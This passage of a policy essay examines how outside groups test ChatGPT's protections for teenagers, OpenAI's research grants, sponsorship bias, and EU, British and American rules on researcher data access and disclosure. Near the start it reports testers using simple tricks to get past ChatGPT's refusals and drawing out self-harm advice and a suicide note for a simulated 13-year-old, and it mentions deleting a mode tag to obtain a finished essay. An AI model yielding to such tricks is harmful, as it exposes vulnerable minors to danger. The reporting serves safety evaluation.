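In another test that October, researchers used four linked pairs of parent and teen accounts and judged 49 (41%) of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful. Two of the parent accounts received alerts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, almost certainly ran the test. Its report *Safety Not Found* also put the share of harmful answers at 41%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The article calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, but credits it with *Fake Friend*, an earlier report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group also used 120 prompts in another test, which Quinn describes in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*.

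The group scored ChatGPT's first answers and then used simple tricks to get round refusals, which raised the share of harmful answers to 82%. Newsroom America reports that the harmful answers included advice on self-harm and a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The article does not include the group's definition of "harmful", the number of people who scored each answer, or a reply from OpenAI.

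The group says ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. This could be true even if two of the four parents received alerts, if the group counted conversations or prompts instead of families. The number of families alerted is probably more useful to a parent, because one alert may be enough to get them to talk with their child.

The result is hard to reconcile with Common Sense's finding that ChatGPT generally refused to provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. The two organisations may have asked different questions or judged the answers by different standards. Publishing every prompt, answer and score, with dangerous details removed, would let others check.

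Readers also can't measure progress by comparing the new figure with the 53% in *Fake Friend*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* explains that the group got the 53% by sending 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's interface for software developers, not through a teenager's account.

Both organisations have their own interests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says its research is helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November over children's safety. Common Sense campaigns on children's use of technology, and the institute behind its tests takes money from industry as well as charitable donors, according to Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI saw a draft of the October assessment and could point out factual errors, but had no say over the findings.

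### What a simulated teenager can't show

Test accounts are good for showing whether a feature works as advertised, and this doesn't require a representative sample. If a tester deletes "@study" and gets a finished essay, a teenager could do the same. But the group chose prompts on dangerous subjects, so the 41% figure does not measure how often real teenagers receive harmful answers. Only OpenAI's logs could show how often teenagers ask about those subjects.

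Neither the logs nor a simulated teenager can show whether real teenagers follow the advice. After the launch, ChatGPT named hotlines less often and suggested talking to a trusted adult more often. This could help if teenagers ignore hotline numbers but sometimes talk to an adult, or it could endanger them if the adults around them are contributing to the problem.

One of Common Sense's invented users was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. The test counted it as a failure if ChatGPT didn't alert a parent. For many families it would be, but alerting Amara's father might have put her in more danger, and other teenagers might stop confiding in anyone if they knew a parent would find out.

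Researchers would have to follow real families to measure these effects. Before the launch, they could have asked OpenAI to turn on alerts for consenting families on randomly chosen dates, so that families still waiting served as a comparison group. They could still compare different alert wordings, or test whether adding advice for parents leads to calmer conversations at home.

### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

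Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI offered $5 million for outside research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, up to $1 million per project. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) gives priority to emotional development, friendships and family relationships, which are among the least studied. Applications closed on 6 October, and OpenAI promised to notify the winners by 13 November.

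One selection criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. Applicants must disclose financial ties to industry. Researchers write their own questions, but a panel of OpenAI's experts and advisers chooses which projects to fund. The panel may prefer research involving ChatGPT, and it considers how well a project complements the company's internal research.

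The call offers researchers no usage data. OpenAI asks applicants to explain how they will recruit participants and to show that they have access to them, which suggests that it expects researchers to find their own. A team could pay teenagers to donate chats, but would still lack the company's records of model versions and experiments.

It also leaves open who will own the results. Grantees must give OpenAI a final report and an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, so the company may learn the results before the public does. The call neither gives OpenAI a right to edit or block publications nor rules one out. It encourages but does not require researchers to publish. It also says they may have to sign a grant agreement with further terms, so they would need to read that agreement to know how independent the project will be.

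SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) criticises the programme because it neither requires researchers to register their studies in advance nor guarantees their right to publish. Both criticisms are fair. The article also argues that the deadline for the update leaves time only for surveys, interviews and similar work, but the update is a progress report. Applicants propose their own completion dates, so a project could follow teenagers for several years.

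Money is a tighter limit. The study of friendships outlined in the previous section would need to start with about 8,400 pupils to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The largest possible grant would come to about $119 per pupil, which would have to cover two years of costs, including staff. Participants in OpenAI and MIT's trial received $100 each for a single month.

### How sponsorship affects results

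*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed papers that compared industry-funded drug and medical-device studies with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that companies test products they already have good reason to believe in, but they can also choose a weak competitor for comparison or leave disappointing results unpublished.

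The effect can be larger when the question is whether a product does harm. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews. They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. The industry may have sought out researchers who already agreed with it, but anyone who read only their reviews would still have been misled.

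These comparisons don't show how large the bias would be in research on chatbots. OpenAI is paying academics to investigate possible harm, whereas a drug company is testing a medicine it hopes to sell. The medical evidence is more useful for identifying where bias enters research and which safeguards might prevent it.

One safeguard is to register studies in advance, as the researchers did for OpenAI and MIT's trial. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is consistent with earlier researchers sometimes choosing their main outcome after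 seeing which one looked best. A study of teenagers could measure loneliness, sleep, grades and friendships, so without registration, researchers could make the same kind of choice.

A guaranteed right to publish protects researchers from a sponsor that wants to block their results. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found in a company-funded study that cheaper thyroid pills worked as well as the sponsor's brand. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish. She withdrew the paper in 1995, shortly before a medical journal was due to print it, and it did not appear until 1997. OpenAI could avoid this by letting grantees publish all their findings after a short, fixed review period in which the company may check only for personal data and confidential information.

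Neither safeguard helps if researchers soften their conclusions because they want another grant. An intermediary can reduce that pressure by choosing the projects itself. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, gets roughly half its core funding from carmakers and half from the American government. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. The Institute had an independent team reanalyse the data, which largely confirmed the findings in 2000.

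An intermediary also needs to be independent of any single company. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new research foundation, and many public-health schools refused to work with the foundation. An institute for research on AI and children would be more credible if several AI companies and a government funded it several years in advance, so that no funder could punish an unwelcome result. It would also need usage data from the companies, whereas the Health Effects Institute could study the air without data from carmakers.

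### The case for taking the money

OpenAI's grants may still pay for research that would otherwise not happen. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered $2 million in an earlier round and drew more than 1,000 applications, or less than $2,000 for each. Many of those applicants probably had no other source of funding. The company also planned to choose the new projects within six weeks of the deadline. Applicants for American government health grants often wait nine months or more, and researchers who want to follow teenagers from age 13 can't collect the first set of answers once those teenagers are 14.

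Refusing the money would not make OpenAI's internal research more open, and would leave outsiders with less evidence of their own. A company-funded study that records teenagers' friendships and sleep, registers its questions and shares its anonymised data with other researchers could be useful even to people who distrust the sponsor, because they could reanalyse the data, as the Health Effects Institute's team did with the pollution studies.

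Several small, reassuring studies could draw attention away from whether a product suits teenagers at all, especially if OpenAI cites them to regulators. Five million dollars can't pay for many large trials, and small ones can easily miss real harm. Grantees could guard against this by stating beforehand the smallest harmful effect their study could reliably detect. Before signing the grant agreement, they could also ask that it include a right to publish and access to records of which version of ChatGPT each consenting participant used.

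## Access for vetted researchers under European and British law

OpenAI's grants provide money but no usage data. In the European Union, academics have a legal right to request such data. Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to the largest online services, and the European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), has set out the procedure since October 2025. On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services that must comply. Two weeks later, apparently no researcher had won approval for a request for non-public data from any company.

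### What researchers can ask for

Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. The threshold takes no account of risk, so a companion app with two million users would not be covered even if most of them were lonely teenagers.

Under the article, researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a company directly for any data that is publicly accessible on its service. This would let them count TikTok videos that promote extreme dieting, but it would give them little from ChatGPT, where almost all conversations are private. To get non-public data, they first need a public authority to approve them and their project, which makes them vetted researchers.

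Their research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge how well a company is reducing them. Article 34 puts these risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health or minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

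Emotional dependence on a chatbot would fit the last group. The law requires companies to consider the severity and probability of a risk, but sets no minimum number of victims. A study of whether chatbots help shy teenagers make friends would have a harder time qualifying, because the right of access exists for studying risks.

### An application for ChatGPT data

Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether ChatGPT's break reminders reduce late-night use by 16- and 17-year-olds. In 2027 she could request the results of any test OpenAI has run on the reminders. She could also ask for a random sample of European accounts, with the times of their conversations, the reminders they received and the ages OpenAI had recorded or estimated.

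Article 40 would avoid the selection bias in donated chats because the company draws the sample. But nobody asks the users for consent, so the psychologist would have a better chance of getting access if she requested the times and categories of conversations without their text.

She would apply through the Commission's online portal. The application can go to the digital services coordinator, the national authority that supervises the law, in her own country or in the one where the company has its EU base. OpenAI's base is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide either way. The Dutch coordinator could only give an opinion.

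The Irish regulator would have 80 working days to check seven conditions, or longer if it gave reasons. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data failed five of the seven. Their team wanted to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the refusal on 19 February 2026.

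| Condition for the researcher | What the coordinator looks for | Result of the TikTok application |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | An employment contract or similar proof | Failed: documents not in an official language of the Irish regulator |
| Is independent of commercial interests | A declaration | Failed: too little detail |
| Discloses the project's funding | The funder, amount and duration | Met |
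| Can keep the data secure and confidential | The risks and the measures against them | Failed: not enough proof |
| Needs the data, for the period requested | Reasons why both are necessary and proportionate | Failed: not enough justification |
| Studies systemic risks or measures against them | A description of the research | Met |
| Will publish the results free of charge | A commitment | Failed: unclear what the team could publish without exposing personal data |

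Goanta and Iamnitchi prepared their security plans to the standard that had won them research grants. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure, and that researchers need their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This favours large universities. Under the second and third conditions, researchers with an OpenAI grant for the same project would have to disclose it, and the coordinator might doubt their independence. Some may therefore have to choose between OpenAI's funding and the legal right to its data.

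If the psychologist met all seven conditions, the coordinator would send OpenAI a reasoned request setting out what data it must provide, how and by when. OpenAI would then have 15 days to ask for changes, and could do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It would also have to propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

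The first ground could matter a great deal in research on well-being. If OpenAI had never tested its reminders, it would have no results to hand over, and Article 40 doesn't let researchers require a company to run an experiment.

Privacy law would give a company a weaker excuse for refusing access than it gave Facebook for shutting down New York University's advertising project in 2021. The delegated act gives companies a legal basis for sharing the personal data covered by a reasoned request, including sensitive data such as health information. The psychologist would need her own legal basis for using the data and would have to assess the risks to the people it describes.

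The coordinator would then have 15 days to decide whether to change the request. If OpenAI disagreed with the decision, it could propose mediation at its own expense, but the decision would stand if the coordinator declined or the two sides reached no agreement. If every step took the maximum time, the psychologist would wait nearly eight months, not counting extensions or court cases. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that a company may also have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law if it believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all.

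For data this sensitive, the coordinator could require a secure processing environment, a computer system run by the company or a third party in which researchers analyse records without taking them away. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, log access and provide enough computing power. OpenAI would also have to supply documentation, such as a record of when it changed the reminders, which people who study donated chats usually lack. If OpenAI ran the system itself, it could see from the logs which records the psychologist had opened, so an outside operator would protect her independence better.

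OpenAI would have no general right to approve her findings. But Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that other academics may be unable to check this kind of research, because the team can't share the data with them.

### How much of ChatGPT the law covers

Researchers can't yet use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to make OpenAI hand over data. The European Commission didn't designate ChatGPT under the Act until the end of August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reported in February that the Commission hoped to decide by the end of March, and that OpenAI had declared 120 million monthly users in the EU the previous October. ChatGPT's search function alone averaged about 159.1 million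 monthly users over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal.

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act a month before ChatGPT's launch, and the law has no category for chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which the law defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. But people may use ChatGPT without searching any website, for example to talk about a divorce.

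In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions in the decision. Both work at AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology and data rights. They see a case for treating the chat function as covered, because Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems". Article 34 also determines which risks researchers may study. OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages.

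The argument for coverage looks stronger for ChatGPT than for Snapchat, because the same chatbot answers with and without a web search, and a user can go from looking up a clinic to describing a panic attack within one conversation. The argument is weakest for long nightly conversations that never involve the web, which matter most in research on dependence. A coordinator, and perhaps a court, will probably have to settle the question when a researcher first requests such conversations.

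ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot on the list, which does not include Claude or Character.AI. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary updated in October, names ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as the latest additions. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users publish anything would fit neither of the law's categories, so it might stay off the list however many people used it. Researchers have a firmer claim to data on AI features within services already on the list, such as Meta's chatbot inside Instagram or the AI Overviews above Google's search results.

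AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, asked for data on Google's AI Overviews in the first week of the new procedure. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the overview. At a conference in Hamburg on 16 September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that coordinators had not approved any applications for non-public data, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The request was therefore probably still under review, although Vermeulen and Lemoine describe AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access for this research. The request concerns the effect on news publishers, so even complete data would reveal little about users' well-being. Nobody is publicly known to have obtained people's conversations with a chatbot under Article 40.

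The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right to data. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts to help, but those experts work for the regulator. These powers are mainly useful for research on the models themselves, and a psychologist can't use them to request records of how teenagers use Claude.

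### Whether researchers can request internal studies

The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and did, how a company personalised its recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests. It doesn't mention internal studies, but it presents the list as current examples and allows for others.

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. On that reading, a company could provide a spreadsheet of daily usage and withhold its interviews with families.

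Project Mercury, Meta's halted study of people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram, illustrates which records might count as data. Participants' questionnaire answers are data by any ordinary definition, and the study resembled an A/B test. It is less clear whether the staff's written interpretations would count, and less clear still whether emails about why Meta stopped the work would. An outside researcher could have used the questionnaire answers to calculate the size of the effect, but not to find out what Meta's managers knew.

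A researcher also has to know or guess that a study exists to request it. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, including data on the risks they have identified, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. Weller called the existing ones highly superficial. Researchers may request data that a catalogue omits, but they would struggle to show that they need a study without knowing what it contains.

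Regulators have more access than researchers. The Commission can demand information from a designated company and inspect its premises. These companies must assess the risks their services pose every year, keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. If OpenAI relied on an unpublished study of teenagers in its assessment, the Commission could read the study even if an academic could not.

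### Applications and refusals so far

Researchers initially planned to use the right heavily. In September 2025 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, published a survey of likely applicants, *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 of the 116 respondents planned to apply within a year and expected to submit 602 applications between them. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the right took effect. Most were for data from social media platforms. Some concerned AI features, but the Commission did not say which.

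People who answer a survey about a new right are probably keener than most to use it, and many may have put off applying until they could read official guidance. Researchers must also apply separately for each company's data. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise colleagues not to apply until they are fully prepared, partly because weak applications delay everyone else's. Ireland's regulator does most of the work, since it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of the survey.

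Weller says coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. That may explain why she knew of no approvals almost 11 months after the portal opened, although the basic time limit is 80 working days.

The Commission's enforcement has so far concerned access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission found that charging for access can unlawfully restrict research, especially when researchers have no other dedicated way to get the data. It also found that companies can't refuse people public data merely because they lack an institutional affiliation or live outside the EU.

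In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for requesting public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides whether the company has broken the law. When the Commission summarised its enforcement of researcher access in May 2026, it mentioned only one fine, against X.

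Approval rates alone don't show how well a company is complying. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin tracks the outcomes that researchers report. According to Bruns, its figures show that X rejects about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three-quarters. But Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research tool as incomplete and full of bugs. They had hoped to use Article 40 to get public posts that the tool failed to return.

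The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate. But the Commission took two years to decide its case against X, which it opened in December 2023. A delay that long would be serious for chatbot research, because the company might have replaced the model by then.

### The British power

Britain has left the EU, so Article 40 doesn't apply there. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, lets the government require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Researchers can't use the act until ministers make regulations setting out who may apply, what they may see and who decides.

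The government appears not to have made any by September 2026, when an independent taskforce published recommendations on access to social media data. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up the taskforce, and Katharine Dommett of the University of Sheffield and Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge chaired it. The taskforce found that researchers still faced significant barriers on subjects including children's well-being (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

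*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that British ministers expect Meta to offer teenagers in the UK protections similar to those in its American settlement, and asks who will be able to establish independently whether the protections work. British researchers can apply under the European scheme, because applicants don't have to be based in the EU, but they would have to study risks there.

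The British power covers services that the Online Safety Act regulates, which are mainly search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that this includes a chatbot that searches several websites or lets users share its output with other users. ChatGPT's search function should therefore qualify, while a companion chatbot that only talks privately with each user might not. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The change would help researchers only if it also brought those chatbots within the research power.

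Regulations under the British act could reach further than Article 40. The act has no threshold of 45 million users, so ministers could include small companion apps. It also refers to "information", a broader word than "data", and the regulations could state that this includes a company's internal findings. Ministers could also require each company to list its studies of users' well-being, to help researchers who don't know what to ask for.

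## American inquiries, laws and bills on disclosure

American academics have no federal right to company data like the one in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but government agencies can demand such data for their own use. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to hand over what they knew about their chatbots' effects on users. Several states have since passed reporting laws, which mostly require companies to disclose much less.

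### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies under oath for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cites media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately checking the effects on children. According to The Washington Times (2025), Commissioner Melissa Holyoak also pointed to reports that employees may have warned their companies about risks to young users.

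The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer 23 sets of questions. Its definition of an AI companion covers generative AI that can simulate human conversation by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment, which is broad enough to include ChatGPT. Companies had to describe how they tested each product before release, which harms they looked for and what standard the product had to meet. They also had to list the safeguards they had considered and give their reasons for rejecting any.

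On minors, the FTC asked companies how they estimate age, how many complaints they receive about each age group, and what times of day young people use the product. It also asked for the daily minutes of use that only the heaviest 5% of users exceed, separately for children under 13 and for teenagers. Those figures could show whether a small group of children chats for hours a day.

One request covers all research, from any date, into a possible link between the product and harm, including interviews, A/B tests and outside studies that the company has read. For each study, the company must give the title, the people responsible, the start and end dates, the number and ages of the participants, the methods and the findings. If the FTC had sent Meta a similar order about Instagram in 2021, Meta would have had to list Project Mercury, its halted study of people who stopped using its apps. Another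 request covers every document about concerns employees or contractors raised about harm.

No request covers studies that managers refused to approve, although employees' complaints might mention some of them. Companies can also ask FTC staff to narrow a request, so they may have handed over less than the standard order requires.

The public will see only part of the companies' answers. The FTC reports confidential commercial information in aggregate or without names, and must normally give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company has marked confidential. The final report could therefore reveal that several companies had found signs of dependence in teenagers, but parents might not learn which ones.

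The FTC appears not to have published its report by early December 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) in June that he expected to publish it "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years, and that he had chosen only a few companies so that the report wouldn't describe an industry that had since changed. Even a report in early 2027 would partly cover products that no longer exist.

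Ferguson also said he wanted to understand the market before taking companies to court. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported a separate investigation on 30 September. The FTC normally keeps the evidence from its investigations private unless it brings a case.

### California's reports on suicide and chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companies that offer companion chatbots in the state. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the act, they must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. The report may contain only three things:

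- the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its procedures for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its procedures for preventing the chatbot from engaging with users about suicidal thoughts or actions

The office must post data from the reports on its website, but the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If two apps each have a million users, and one app's company reports 3,000 referrals and the other's reports 300, the second app may have fewer suicidal users, or its software may miss most of them. One distressed person could also account for dozens of referrals. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have or how many cases their software misses.

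An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject of suicide. An analysis for the California State Assembly also describes regular audits by an outside body. None of this is in the final act. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), says many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request.

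People injured by a violation of the act can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Discovery in such a case could reveal far more than the annual reports do.

### Which employees can report a danger

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California passed in September 2025, deals mainly with catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Developers must publish a summary of a new model's features and risks before releasing it, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bill exempts these reports from public-records requests. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency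 Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's guide written before the governor signed the bill, the office will publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year from 2027.

SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation if they report certain dangers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents can report a catastrophic risk even if their company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

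Harm to users' well-being doesn't meet this definition. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 households, these would be separate incidents, and probably not of a kind the definition covers.

California's general labour law protects any employee who reports to a government agency what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Suppose a researcher finds that a new feature makes lonely teenagers lonelier, and her manager shelves the study. If the company is telling parents that the feature reduces loneliness, she could reasonably suspect illegal deception and report it to the state's attorney general. If the company has made no public statement about loneliness and broken no other law, she may have no protection.

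Neither law covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety. Both protect reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, to whom Frances Haugen gave Facebook's documents.

The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, a trivial sum for a large AI developer. But an employee can also sue for damages, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports of substantial dangers to public health without requiring 50 victims.

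### Virginia's report on the information gap

JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and 16 of them had become law by the end of July. Several states, including Oregon, Washington and Colorado, modelled their proposals on SB 243. JCOTS lists the provisions that most proposals share, including annual reports on safety and adverse incidents. The list doesn't include independent audits, publication of internal research or access for outside researchers, although individual laws may go further.

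Virginia's legislators considered two bills in 2026 and sent both to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study. House Bill 635 would have required companies to publish the results of their safety tests, an anonymised catalogue of incidents and quarterly figures on matters such as crisis referrals. Senate Bill 796 would have required companies to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or severe injury they knew to be linked to their chatbot.

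The resulting JCOTS report describes two obstacles to good policy. One is that AI products change faster than researchers can study them or legislators can regulate them. The other is that companies hold the test results and usage data, so governments and academics have to gather evidence slowly by other means. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lacked independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. It concluded that the harm some users have suffered is enough to justify legislation, even though researchers can't yet say how common such harm is or what causes it.

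If Virginia's legislators try again, JCOTS suggests that they:

- require companies to file an assessment of their models' emotional and relational risks with the state's behavioural health department
- require companies to report adverse incidents, including crisis referrals and inappropriate replies to people in crisis, to the behavioural health and public health departments
- require an annual report to the behavioural health department on users' complaints
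- have the behavioural health department collect data from local mental-health services on crises linked to digital products
- let the attorney general investigate violations and impose fines
- have JCOTS review the quality of the information after one year and recommend improvements

JCOTS also recommends rules for the chatbots themselves, covering both companion apps and general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Companies would have to remind all users every two hours to take a break, make it easy to leave a conversation, and provide a default version that limits flattery and excludes romantic conversation. Minors' accounts would start with the strictest settings, which parents could relax.

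The data from mental-health services could be the most valuable part of the plan, because it doesn't come from the companies. Clinicians can see what happened to someone after they closed the app. But they see only people who needed help, so researchers would still need usage data to estimate how common these crises are among all users.

Most of the remaining proposals would give information to the state rather than to outside researchers. None would require companies to share usage data with academics or publish internal research, and JCOTS doesn't say whether state departments would publish what they received. House Bill 635 went further on publication. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to carry out an AI law effectively.

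### Bills in Congress and the attempt to override the states

A 2023 Senate bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have required large social media platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill covered services on which users share content with one another, so it would have missed most private conversations with chatbots.

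The main chatbot bills in the current Congress would fund or require some new research, but neither JCOTS nor the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, mentions a provision in any of them that would give independent researchers access to company data. The table draws on JCOTS and on ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

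| Bill | New research or assessment | Other main provisions | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE BOTs Act | Four-year government study of chatbots' risks and benefits for minors' mental health | Break reminders and crisis referrals for minors; overrides state laws on the same matters | Introduced in December 2025; ITIF says the KIDS Act includes it |
| KIDS Act | No separate study listed | Parental controls, privacy settings and crisis resources for minors | Passed the House in June 2026 |
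| GUARD Act | None listed | Bans AI companions for minors and requires age checks | A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | National Science Foundation study of effects on children's social development | Parental controls and a ban on targeted advertising | Introduced in April 2026 |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Safety assessments of chatbots | Bars chatbots from implying that they hold a professional licence | Introduced in July 2026 |

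JCOTS describes a CHATBOT Act that mainly restricts claims about professional licences, so two bills may share that name. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

The four-year study in the SAFE BOTs Act could follow the same children from age 13 to 17, long enough to see some friendships form and end. But JCOTS's summary doesn't mention any power to obtain companies' records. Without those records, the researchers would have to rely mainly on questionnaires and donated chats.

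The same bill could weaken California's reporting requirements. The bill and California's SB 243 both deal with crisis referrals, so if the bill passed, a company could argue that it overrides SB 243, including the requirement to file annual reports.

The White House has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and MLex reported in June 2026 that efforts to block state regulation were still meeting resistance.

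According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because the order made an exception for child safety. That exception applies to the legislation the White House would ask Congress to pass, and doesn't rule out lawsuits against the states. It may still have given legislators a reason to leave adults out of their bills, even though adults were among the users whose delusions and suicides prompted much of the concern.

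### Arguments against compulsory disclosure

ITIF, which receives some of its funding from technology companies, wants companies to disclose paid content in chatbots' replies, and it praises laws that require crisis referrals and reports on those referrals. It also wants Congress to fund more research on how AI companions affect children. But it opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, mandatory warning labels, time limits and restrictions on flattery. ITIF argues that legislators who act without enough data could deprive young people of useful tools.

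This is a reasonable argument for gathering more data, but ITIF does not call for outsiders to see the data companies already have. ITIF's argument against restricting flattery relies partly on Anthropic's finding that only 9% of Claude's answers were sycophantic, which outsiders can't check without access to the conversations. ITIF also says SB 243 requires reports on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, but the act requires only a count of referrals and a description of procedures.

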